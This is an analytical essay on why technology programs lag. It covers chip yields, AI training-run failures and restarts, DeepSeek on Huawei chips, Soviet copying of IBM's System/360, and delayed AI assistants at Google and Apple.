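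TSMC's first 7-nanometer process did not use EUV either. It packed transistors about as densely as Intel's, but its finest wires were slightly further apart, so double patterning was enough. This suggests that Intel failed mainly at choosing what to build. The mistake was less obvious at the time, because Intel's 14-nanometer process had also aimed to more than double transistor density, and it had worked after a delay of about a year.

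The order in which Intel released its products also fits the yield formula. The 2019 laptop chips measured about 120 square millimeters. The largest 10-nanometer server chips, which measured more than 600 square millimeters, came out in April 2021. Server chips also need longer testing, so yield is probably not the only reason they came later.

### Restarting a training run

A large training run looks even more fragile than a chip, because thousands of processors work in step and a fault in one can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes Meta's log of 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 H100s. Llama 3 is an old model, but few developers have published such a detailed record. The run stopped 466 times, 47 of them planned. The other 419 stops were unexpected and came about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them.

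The run could finish despite faults over its 54 days only because training software regularly saves a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one. Useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so each stop lost less than 17 minutes on average. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

How much progress a training run keeps after faults depends on how often it saves. Suppose faults strike at random every three hours on average. If the run saves a checkpoint every twelve hours, it has a 2% chance of reaching the next one without a fault, and only about 7% of its time produces progress that it keeps. If it saves every half hour, that share rises to 92%, ignoring the time that saving and restarting take. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes developers who restarted their early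 runs by hand and lost a lot of progress. A month later, they were saving more often and had added a way to save before stopping a job.

Larger clusters fail more often, but engineers can limit the increase. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta showing that a job on 1,024 processors ran for 7.9 hours between failures and one on 16,000 ran for 2.7 hours. If failures had grown in proportion to the number of processors, the second figure would have been about half an hour. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept a more recent run on 9,600 processors doing useful training 97% of the time for three months.

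### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Restarting a training run does not help if the cause of the fault is still there. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. That August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run for its next model on Ascend, even with Huawei engineers on site (recounted in The Decoder, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*).

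According to SiliconANGLE (2025), critics of Huawei's chips pointed to poor stability, slow links between chips and inferior software, rather than a lack of processing power. Huawei claimed that its newest server, with 384 of the chips, beat Nvidia's rival system on raw speed. The account of the failed run comes from unnamed sources, so it is uncertain which of the three weaknesses stopped it.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on Ascend chips. With the published settings, the system reached only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. The chips' matrix units were over 90% busy during ordinary matrix multiplication, but communication between chips took up 52% of the processing time. The routines for DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism also left the arithmetic units mostly idle while data moved. The team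 raised the speed to 34.22% of the peak by rewriting software and reorganizing the work, as if it had almost tripled its supply of chips. This was additional training of a finished model, so it does not show that Ascend can handle a frontier pretraining run.

It is less clear how far DeepSeek itself has got with training on Huawei chips. When V4 came out in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, Baptista reported for Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips, and an unnamed American official said that it had. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports only that the company tested one technique, which runs communication and computation at the same time, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful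 at running models but struggling with training.

DeepSeek has since put much more work into Ascend. On September 30 it released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. Training its next model, V5, would be a harder test. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do this on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026) in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

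The failed run did not sink DeepSeek, which was only about eight months behind the leader in spring 2026. DeepSeek could fall back on Nvidia chips, whereas the O-ring model assumes that a failed part has no backup. The same fault would do much more harm to a developer that export controls had cut off from Nvidia entirely.

### What an AI lab can retry

The O-ring model overstates how fragile AI development is, because an engineer can correct a program and run it again, while a chipmaker usually can't repair a wafer after a bad step. Suppose a project has 500 steps and each attempt at a step works 99% of the time. If the team can test each step and repeat it once if it fails, the chance that every step succeeds rises from 0.7% to 95%. Kremer also considers work in which people catch mistakes between stages. In that version, the best workers do the late stages, where a mistake destroys the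 most earlier work.

But the team has to notice a failure before it can retry. If its tests miss one failure in ten, the 95% falls to 58%. Some training faults produce no error message. ByteDance's system finds them by watching for sudden jumps in the model's prediction error, which appear after the damage has begun. A retry can also run into the same problem. When DeepSeek returned V4 to an earlier checkpoint, such jumps came back until its engineers worked out two fixes.

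Chipmakers can start another wafer, but they lose months. Labs can cheaply repeat small experiments, evaluations and crashed jobs. They can also redo most post-training, because they still have the base model.

Choosing the design and data for a large base model is closer to chipmaking, since some flaws appear only at full size. Building a data center and moving to a new kind of chip are also like chipmaking, because many parts have to work together before a lab learns much. Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. A lab can retrain a model after finding a faulty grader, but until then the model's scores may look excellent.

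Labs can reduce the risk by changing fewer things at once, as TSMC did. DeepSeek may not be able to do this with V5 if it combines a new model design with chips on which it has never publicly completed a full pretraining run.

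## Incentives and coordination, tested on Soviet computing

A program can also reduce its risk by copying a design that already works. The Soviet Union tried this in the late 1960s, when it decided to build its own versions of IBM's System/360 computers. It had able engineers, a large budget and IBM's manuals, but it stayed years behind. One explanation is that Soviet factories had little reason to build what computer users needed.

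### What Soviet factories had reason to build

A private company that keeps losing money eventually has to stop or change course, but a Soviet enterprise could expect its ministry to cover the losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this expectation the soft budget constraint.

Suppose a plant can develop a new computer for 100 million rubles, with a one in five chance of earning 300 million and otherwise earning nothing. On average the project loses 40 million rubles. If the ministry covers the loss whenever the computer fails, the plant gains 200 million if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, for an average gain of 40 million. The plant will want to start the project, and it has little reason to stop when early tests go badly.

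Soviet managers worried more about quotas than profits. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, explains that a computer plant's main target might be the number of central processors it made. Peripherals, such as disk drives and printers, counted for less, so they got less attention. A manager who beat his quota by a wide margin risked a higher one the next year. Introducing a new model meant finding new suppliers and retraining staff, and he could not raise his prices to cover the cost.

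Planners also chose each plant's customers. A dissatisfied customer could not buy elsewhere, so a plant lost little by neglecting installation and repairs. American computer makers put much of their effort into service, and Goodman attributes IBM's large market share to that service rather than to better machines.

Ministries had little reason to cooperate. In 1966–67 the ministry for instruments and automation began developing computers that used the IBM System/360's instructions. The Ministry of the Radio Industry then led a separate, much larger project to copy the same family of computers.

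### Lebedev's machines and the BESM-6

Soviet engineers started close to the frontier. In 1948, Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev began work on a computer called the MESM, and they had it running in 1951. According to Goodman, it was the first electronic computer in continental Europe that stored its own program, and it came two years after Britain's EDSAC.

For years, Lebedev's BESM-6, which a state commission accepted in 1967, was the most powerful Soviet computer in series production. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), since declassified, lists the BESM-6 as taking 1.1 millionths of a second to add two numbers. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most widely used Soviet machine for data processing, took at least 25 millionths.

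The editor's introduction to Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) argues that Soviet designers made up for poor components with clever designs, and that their early machines were often better at pure calculation than Western ones. The BESM-6 supports this only in part. Its processor was about as fast as the American CDC 3600's but much slower than the CDC 6600's of 1963–64. The machine also had too little memory and unreliable peripherals, and Soviet factories built only a little over 150 in twelve years.

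The Soviet Union lagged much further behind the United States in the number of computers it made than in their design. Goodman estimates that the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years. IBM made more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. American companies had discovered that businesses wanted computers for payrolls and stock records, while Soviet designers were still building mainly for scientists. Soviet users had to write most of their own programs and repair their own machines. Many changed the hardware so much that they could not share programs even with owners of the same model.

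A compatible family of computers would have helped, because a program written for a small model also runs on the larger ones, so a growing enterprise can change machines without rewriting its programs. In 1965 the Soviet Union began making a family of its own design, the Ural-10 series, but the machines were hard to program and badly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that more than 1,000 were made over at least seven years of production, whereas IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970.

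### The decision to copy IBM

The Soviet plan for 1966 called for a study of another family of computers, with speeds from 10,000 to a million operations a second. The family became the Ryad ("row") series, also called the Unified System or ES. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* is an account by V. K. Levin, whose design bureau carried out the pilot study.

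The government first gave the project to Lebedev's institute in Moscow. Its scientists were skeptical of System/360's structure and of the idea of a compatible family. They and most other leading designers were busy getting their existing computers into production, and each thought his own design had plenty of unused potential.

The engineers V. S. Starkman and V. S. Lapin studied System/360 in detail and did the most to convince others that the Soviet Union could build a compatible version. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn concluded that the new machines had to reproduce the structure of the machine they were modeled on exactly, so that they could run existing software. East Germany, which was already copying IBM, later argued for the same choice.

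Others wanted a European partner. Mikhail Sulim, who ran the ministry's computer department, was interested in working with French companies. The government considered licenses from Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens until the end of 1969, when System/360 was finally chosen. The government had never provided the foreign currency for a license, and IBM's manuals were much easier to get. Some Soviet bookshops even sold translations of them.

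Participants still disagreed about the decision to follow IBM decades later. Boris Rameev, who designed the Ural family, described fierce arguments in 1969 over whether to follow IBM or ICL. Levin dismisses them as a personal quarrel among a few people, because the two systems were so similar. Sulim concluded that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one" (quoted in Cappiello 2010, *Minding the Gap*). All three men had careers tied to the choice. Using declassified Soviet documents, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) found in *How IBM Won* that by 1967 the leadership had accepted that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing. They attribute the decision partly to ministries that put their own interests first and partly to leaders who did not understand how important computers were.

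Copying IBM's System/360 promised to save much software work. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for it, and the Soviet Union could get most of them without much difficulty. Copying also removed the risk of choosing a bad design, as had just happened with the Ural-10.

### What the copiers still had to master

System/360's architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that its programs rely on. Two computers with the same architecture can run the same programs even if their circuits differ. Soviet engineers could copy the architecture from manuals, but they had to work out how to manufacture all the hardware that implemented it.

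The circuits caused trouble from the start. In most of these computers, microcode breaks each instruction into small steps for the circuits to carry out. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) explains that IBM's microcode was practically useless to the Soviet designers because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. They seem to have tried it anyway on an early model, the ES-1020, which may be why the first machines failed.

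The larger ES-1050 is another example of the problem of tacit knowledge, because its designers seem to have relied too much on published material and talked to too few people. Western articles had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the Soviet designers used twelve. American designers typically used no more than four for a similar number of components, because boards with more layers had poor yields. The Soviet team may not have realized that the Americans had lost their enthusiasm for them. The ES-1050's circuits also ran very hot, and some of the machines reportedly barely worked for long periods after installation.

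Disk drives were an even more serious weakness, since much of IBM's software needed large ones. Most early Ryads had Bulgarian drives that held 7.25 megabytes or imported drives that held 30. Dust got into the poorly made drives, and temperature changes made their metal parts expand. Engineers also had to adapt IBM's operating systems, which Western experts estimated took about as long as IBM had spent writing the originals. The adapted systems kept IBM's English commands, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

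Many customers got little help after delivery. Goodman reports that replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or at most days in the United States. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer kept overheating, and the institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the standard fifteen.

### Planned and actual results

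Factories were supposed to start making Ryads in 1970, but series production of the smaller models began only in late 1972, and the two largest were still under development in 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the Soviet Union and its allies made 1,701 machines, including a few prototypes, during the 1971–75 five-year plan. Annual output rose from 10 in 1971 to 206 in 1973 and 886 in 1975.

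The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the Soviet government never published a target. The CIA calculated that the total was only 10–15% of the expected number, based on a senior planner's hint that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available. But according to its 1973 study, the same official spoke of third-generation computers, which would include other Soviet families as well as Ryads. Goodman cites a higher estimate, that production may have reached a third of the plan.

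The machines also fell short of their specifications, according to the CIA's 1977 figures. Speeds are in thousands of operations a second and memory in thousands of characters.

| Model and main producer | Planned speed | Actual speed | Planned memory | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010, Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020, Soviet Union | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030, Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
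| ES-1040, East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

Memory was a worse problem than speed, because a computer with a quarter of the intended memory may be unable to run a program at all, while one that is 20% slow only finishes its work late.

IBM first produced System/360 in 1964–65, so its Soviet counterpart was seven or eight years behind. IBM's next family, System/370, appeared in 1970–71. In 1980, about nine years later, the CIA described production of the Soviet equivalents, called Ryad II, as just getting under way, so the lag had grown a little. The agency expected the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers of the late 1980s to be comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

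A follower that waits to copy each new model will stay behind if it works no faster than the leader. Suppose both need six years to develop a generation of computers, and the follower starts when the leader's machine goes on sale. The follower finishes six years later, just as the leader releases the next generation. To catch up, it has to copy faster than the leader invents, or start work on the next generation before the leader releases its own.

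### OGAS and the ministries

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy, later known as OGAS. His design linked a center in Moscow to regional centers and up to 20,000 local sites, so that planners could see what factories were producing and what they lacked. Glushkov warned that unless administrative methods changed, the entire adult population would be working in administration by 1980.

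The network would also have changed who controlled economic information. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's statistics, objected to Glushkov's design and then took over planning the network. In 1966 it and the radio industry issued a pilot plan. Levin recalls that the plan reached no concrete conclusions about which computers to develop and didn't set out how to make them.

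Glushkov tried again, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, discussed OGAS in October 1970. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, opposed it. The leadership approved a much weaker program, under which ministries kept building their own information systems, many of which could not exchange data. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, blames rivalry among self-interested institutions. The historian Slava Gerovitch, whom Cappiello quotes, says that the Soviet Union praised cybernetics, the science of control and communication, but stalled its practical projects.

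American researchers had an easier time. In 1963 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote to colleagues asking them to make their systems compatible so that computers at different centers could exchange data. The Defense Department later paid for ARPANET, which grew into the internet. But ARPANET was built to connect research centers that wanted to share computers, not to run an economy, so its success is little evidence of whether OGAS could have worked under better management.

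Even if every ministry had cooperated, Glushkov would have lacked equipment. The CIA expected perhaps 5,000 Ryad computers to be at work in the Soviet Union by 1980, in fewer than 5% of its roughly 50,000 industrial enterprises, and saw no prospect of good links between them. Factories also had reasons to hide what they were doing, since many relied on unofficial deals and secret funds to get supplies, and honest computer records would have exposed these to auditors. Conflict between ministries is enough to explain why OGAS did not get a fair trial, but it probably would not have worked even with one.

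### Export controls and the decision to copy

The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. These controls clearly did some damage. By 1973 the Soviet Union had been unable to buy a complete factory for integrated circuits. Washington had also refused to let an American company export two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs, which the Ryad program badly needed.

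But the controls did not keep out all foreign technology. Soviet agents obtained System/360 computers in the 1960s, and Soviet factories used a good deal of American, British, Japanese and French equipment to make circuits. The Soviet government also kept its own specialists from learning all they legally could. Goodman points out that it restricted their foreign travel and made it hard to spread imported technology inside the country.

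Sweden faced American controls too. Its government planned to buy American computers until it learned in 1948 that export rules would be tight, and then it built its own (Yang 2025, *The First Compute Arms Race*). One of them, the BESK, was briefly the fastest computer in the world in 1953. Yang writes that looser American controls in the 1960s, and the competition from IBM that followed, helped destroy Sweden's computer industry. The comparison with the Soviet Union is limited because building a computer in 1953 did not require an integrated circuit factory, and Swedish researchers could talk freely to American ones. Still, export controls alone do not make a country fall behind. The controls probably lengthened the Soviet lag by a few years, mostly by keeping out the machinery for making circuits and disks.

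Cappiello suggests that loosening export controls also did harm. In her account, the United States began to allow some computer technology into Eastern Europe, and within months, in 1967, the Soviet government turned from its own research to foreign designs. She infers the connection mainly from the timing. However, Levin was already leaning toward System/360 in mid-1966, and the Dorodnitsyn commission backed exact copying in January 1967. Better access to Western technology may have made copying more attractive, but Soviet engineers also had their own reasons to choose it.

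Copying IBM's System/360 does not seem to explain the Soviet lag by itself. The lag was already large when the Soviets chose to copy, although copying did tie their designers to IBM's schedule and take resources from local projects. The Ural-10 is poor evidence that they would have done better alone. Soviet factories made about 1,370 of the two main Ryad models in five years, probably more than the total number of Ural-10 series machines ever made. Copying System/360 had also worked elsewhere. Goodman calls Japanese companies, which had competitors and demanding customers, the most successful users of this strategy.

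The Soviet Union kept building other computers too. The CIA estimated that Ryads made up less than 20% of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. The rest included military, scientific and industrial machines, though several of those also followed American designs.

### Weak components or weak incentives

A shortage of components best explains the missing computers. In 1973 the CIA estimated that building 3,000 small Ryads a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits and 10,000 disk drives. It put Soviet output in 1972 at 30 to 40 million circuits and almost no disk drives. The armed forces also had first choice of the better circuits. When circuit production rose after 1973, Ryad production rose with it.

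The shortage does not explain why computers stood idle after delivery. Goodman says that by 1979 the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could properly support. Soviet computers ran 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western users thought at least 16 hours were needed to justify the cost, and they took two and a half to three times as many people to run. Libraries for sharing programs also worked badly, though they need few scarce parts. Incentives are a much stronger explanation here, because the neglected jobs did little for a plant's quota.

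East Germany is a useful check on this explanation because it also had a planned economy and its ES-1040 belonged to the same program. Yet an American manufacturer examined the machine and found it highly reliable, and it ran an unmodified IBM operating system. East German engineers had spent at least 7,000 person-years on the copy, and they had much better access to West German companies and Western parts. A planned economy could therefore make a good computer. However, East Germany was making only about 100 a year by the end of 1975, so it never had to support thousands of ordinary users.

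The evidence for the soft budget constraint is less direct. The Soviet leadership went ahead with Ryad II although the first series was late and below specification, as we would expect if failure brought no financial penalty. But a sensible company might have done the same, because by then it would have had trained staff, working factories and rising output, and starting again would have wasted them.

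### A failed catch-up or a successful modernization

Ryad users had reason to consider the program at least a partial success. They got card readers that no longer jammed half the time, printers that could print Russian letters, and disk storage. Publishers printed programming books in runs of 50,000 to 100,000, when a run of 10,000 had recently been considered large. Goodman judged that by 1979 only the United States made more computer hardware. The Eastern Bloc's governments were satisfied enough to copy IBM's next family of computers too.

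This objection is right about the planners' goal. They wanted a proven machine that would make the economy more efficient, and they accepted that it would be an old one. That choice led to a permanent lag, which better factories would have shortened but not removed. The slow start was also partly a choice. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better transistorized computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, but it had other priorities.

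The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb by 1949 and put the first person into orbit in 1961, so central planning did not prevent it from mastering difficult technology. Goodman attributes this to the Party's ability to concentrate people and materials on a few projects and force ministries to cooperate. These projects operated partly outside the ordinary economy. Their customer, the armed forces, was also powerful enough to reject poor service, and rockets that failed to fly could not be used to meet a quota.

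General-purpose computing needed thousands of plants, institutes and offices to find uses for their machines and get help when they broke, and the Party could not intervene for each of them. The poor maintenance, neglected peripherals and conflict over OGAS were therefore failures of the system, and more ambitious goals would not have fixed them. The component shortage resulted from both the system and the government's priorities, since Soviet factories had low yields and the government had decided to supply the military first.

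A state's success with weapons is therefore better evidence about a single, closely supervised training run than about getting useful AI into thousands of organizations. It also matters whether users can refuse a bad model. If a ministry orders its agencies to use a domestic model and measures success by counting installations, the figures may look good for years while the agencies do their real work without the model.

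A forecaster can also read too much into early failure. In 1973, with the Ryad program three years late, the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc would probably make only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. It expected the obsolete Minsk-32 to remain the standard machine, with output rising to 900 a year. By the CIA's later count, the bloc made 886 Ryads in 1975, and Minsk-32 production had ended by the close of that year. The agency was right that the Soviet Union would miss its targets and stay behind IBM, but it underestimated how quickly a late program could grow once its factories had the parts.

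## Companies that had the technology and launched late

Google, Apple and Amazon were all late with AI assistants, although they had far more money than the start-ups that beat them. They also had competitors and demanding customers, unlike a Soviet computer plant, which could neglect its users because they had no other supplier. Google was late even though its own researchers had invented the network design used in everyone else's chatbots.

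### Why an established company can be slow

A company can understand every part of a new product and still not understand how the parts work together. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, use the example of a company that makes ceiling fans. A portable fan has much the same motor and blade, but its motor sits beside the blade in the room, so the motor's size affects the blade and the housing in new ways. They call this an architectural innovation, a change that leaves the basic idea of each component alone but alters the links between the components.

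Once a product's design is settled, the company organizes itself around it. At a fan maker, for example, the motor and blade teams meet every week because the design made those meetings useful. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which fixes to try first. These habits save time until a new design changes how the parts work together, and then people keep having the same discussions. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers designed a hood in a thinner, stronger steel using methods that had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why", and the hood shook with the engine.

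Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive small copier and lost half its market share in that time.

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of machines that align patterns on chips. They gathered data on every product those companies developed between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The links between the machine's parts changed significantly four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it offered several examples, so the apparently very high failure rate of its established companies can't be used as a base rate for other industries.

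Clayton Christensen's book *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) gives a different explanation, which applies even when engineers fully understand the new product. A new technology often starts out worse by the standards of a company's best customers and earns less per sale, so managers sensibly invest elsewhere. The disk-drive maker Seagate had working prototypes of a smaller drive by 1985, but shelved the project because its main customers made desktop computers and wanted more storage. Former employees helped found a rival, Conner Peripherals, which sold small drives to makers of smaller computers. Seagate didn't ship its own until 1988.

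An established company also has more to lose from a public mistake. Suppose two companies have the same product, and launching it would add $1 billion to either company's value but carries a one in ten chance of an embarrassing failure that destroys 5% of the company's value. For a company worth $1 trillion, the expected loss is $5 billion, so it should wait. For a start-up worth $20 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, so it should launch.

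Finally, a company may launch late because no one has the authority to launch. If different executives run research, product and marketing, each can block a decision and none is accountable for the result.

| Cause of delay | What should happen if it is at work | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| New links between known parts | Parts work alone and fail together, and the company first tries to extend the old product | A redesign from scratch |
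| Threat to existing revenue | A prototype works, but managers give it little money | A rival that takes the revenue anyway |
| Cost of public errors | The company tests the product privately and limits who can use it | A rival's launch, which makes waiting costlier |
| Divided authority | Teams duplicate work and blame each other | One person in charge |

### Google before and after ChatGPT

In June 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later. Google also adopted it fairly quickly, adding a transformer called BERT to its search engine in October 2019 to interpret queries. BERT improved one component of an existing product, the kind of change that Henderson and Clark would expect an established company to handle well.

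Google handled chatbots, a new product, very differently. In January 2020 its researchers described a chatbot called Meena. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives turned down requests to release it because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it inside the company until August 2022, when it began letting small groups of outsiders try restricted demonstrations. By then Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left to found Character.AI, much as Seagate employees had left to make small drives.

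OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within three weeks, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company faced much more reputational risk than a small start-up.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. An advertisement included an answer from Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken it in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, more than three times what OpenAI was then reportedly worth. The error probably caused only part of that loss, because Microsoft had demonstrated a search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before, which also gave investors good reason to worry. Microsoft's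 demonstration contained mistakes too, but they attracted much less attention.

Bard opened to the public on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Google could not have released it that quickly without already being able to build a chatbot, so the risk of public errors explains much of the delay. That risk does not explain why Bard was clearly worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. At Stanford in December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had invested too little in scaling up the transformer and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say stupid things.

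It is harder to establish that fear for existing revenue held Google back. Search and related advertising brought in about $162 billion in 2022, some 57% of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. The reported objections to releasing the chatbots were about safety and quality, although executives would have had little reason to mention revenue. Search revenue grew to about $198 billion in 2024, so if Google did hold back for fear of losing it, the fear was exaggerated, at least for those years.

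Google also had two separate AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. In March 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla study, which found that training on roughly 20 fragments of text per parameter produces the best model for a given amount of compute. A week later, researchers at Google presented PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion fragments, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, Google would have got a better model from the same compute with about a quarter of the parameters and nearly four times as much text. PaLM was finished by the time the study came out, but its designers might have learned of the result sooner if the two laboratories had worked together more closely.

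Google merged the two laboratories on April 20, 2023, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The merged lab's first family of models, Gemini, came out that December.

### How long Google's recovery took

Google's recovery took anywhere from fourteen months to three years, depending on what counts as recovery.

| Milestone | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Months after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
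| Gemini Ultra released, roughly level with GPT-4 | February 2024 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro first on the Arena leaderboard | March 2025 | 28 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 first on both Arena and Artificial Analysis' index | November 2025 | 36 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon first on Artificial Analysis' index | October 2026 | 47 | 42 |

Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4 eleven months after GPT-4's release, so Google was still outside the six-month limit in early 2024. It was within the limit by March 2025 at the latest, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was competitive with reasoning models OpenAI had released only a few months earlier. After Gemini 3 came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" of his own. Google has not kept the lead since, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks.

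Google had public setbacks during its recovery. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after the model produced historically absurd images, such as racially diverse German soldiers in the Second World War. Three months later, Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza. Anyone judging Google by these failures would have thought it was getting worse, but its models were catching up.

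Google already had most of what it needed before ChatGPT. It had owned DeepMind since 2014 and had used AI chips of its own design since 2015. It trained Gemini 3 on those chips, so it did not have to wait for Nvidia. Alphabet made about $60 billion in profit in 2022 and $100 billion in 2024, which paid for years of catching up. But Google did have to rehire Shazeer, who returned in August 2024 to help lead Gemini, in a deal with Character.AI that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

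It is unclear how much the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind helped. Gemini came out less than eight months later, as we would expect if divided authority had been a problem. But Google also gave its language models far more compute and attention in those months, and that alone might have been enough to produce Gemini that quickly.

### Apple announces a Siri that does not work yet

Apple delayed a product it had already promised. On June 10, 2024, at its annual developer conference, it announced a version of its voice assistant Siri that would draw on a user's messages, emails and photos and take actions inside apps. It showed the features in a video mock-up and advertised them as a reason to buy the iPhone 16.

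Accounts differ on what Apple had at the time. Bloomberg reported that it had only a barely working prototype, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). heise online's *Apple software boss* (2025) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said a first version was ready just before the conference and that he was confident of releasing it by December, or by spring at the latest. Both accounts could be true, since a prototype that works in a demonstration can still fail for ordinary users.

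Federighi tried Apple's AI-enhanced Siri on his own phone weeks before its planned release in April 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (Tsai, 2025). Many of the advertised features, such as finding a driver's license number, didn't work. Apple first postponed the release to May, then said on March 7 that the features would come "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025).

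Robby Walker, who oversaw Siri, told his staff that month that the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. He also showed them Siri finding his own license number, so the feature that failed for Federighi sometimes worked. An assistant with that record is too unreliable for longer tasks. If a task takes three steps and each independently works 80% of the time, all three work 51% of the time, or 30% if each works two-thirds of the time.

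### The old Siri and the new one

The main technical problem closely resembles the one Henderson and Clark describe. Apple had split Siri in two to get the new features out quickly, with old code still setting alarms and new code handling requests that needed personal data. In the Bloomberg investigation that Tsai quotes, employees said that individual features looked good, but that when they merged the code, things began "to fall apart". In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (June 2025), Federighi blamed "the limitations of the V1 architecture", and Apple switched to a second design.

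Henderson and Clark's theory doesn't fit this case perfectly, because it is about familiar components in a new arrangement. The large language model in the new Siri was a new kind of component, and Apple had little experience with it. Henderson and Clark would probably place the change between architectural and radical, their term for innovation that replaces both the components and the links between them. A radical change should be easier to recognize than an architectural one, which makes Apple's choice to build on the old Siri harder to excuse.

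Apple was also short of compute, partly because it had bought AI chips too cautiously. Rivals took the supply, which slowed the training of Apple's models, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly*. The article also describes a dispute over blame, in which John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, held that the marketing teams had promoted unfinished features. Tsai cites a *Financial Times* count of around a dozen AI researchers who left Apple for rivals between January and August 2025, including Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's models and went to Meta.

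In March 2025 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, moved Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset and who reported to Federighi. Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability "to execute on product development", according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2025) cites. In December Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down as head of AI and would leave in the spring. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025), which reported the announcement, put Apple's entry into generative AI two years behind ChatGPT. The new Siri came out eighteen months after Rockwell took over, so replacing the leader did not bring a quick release.

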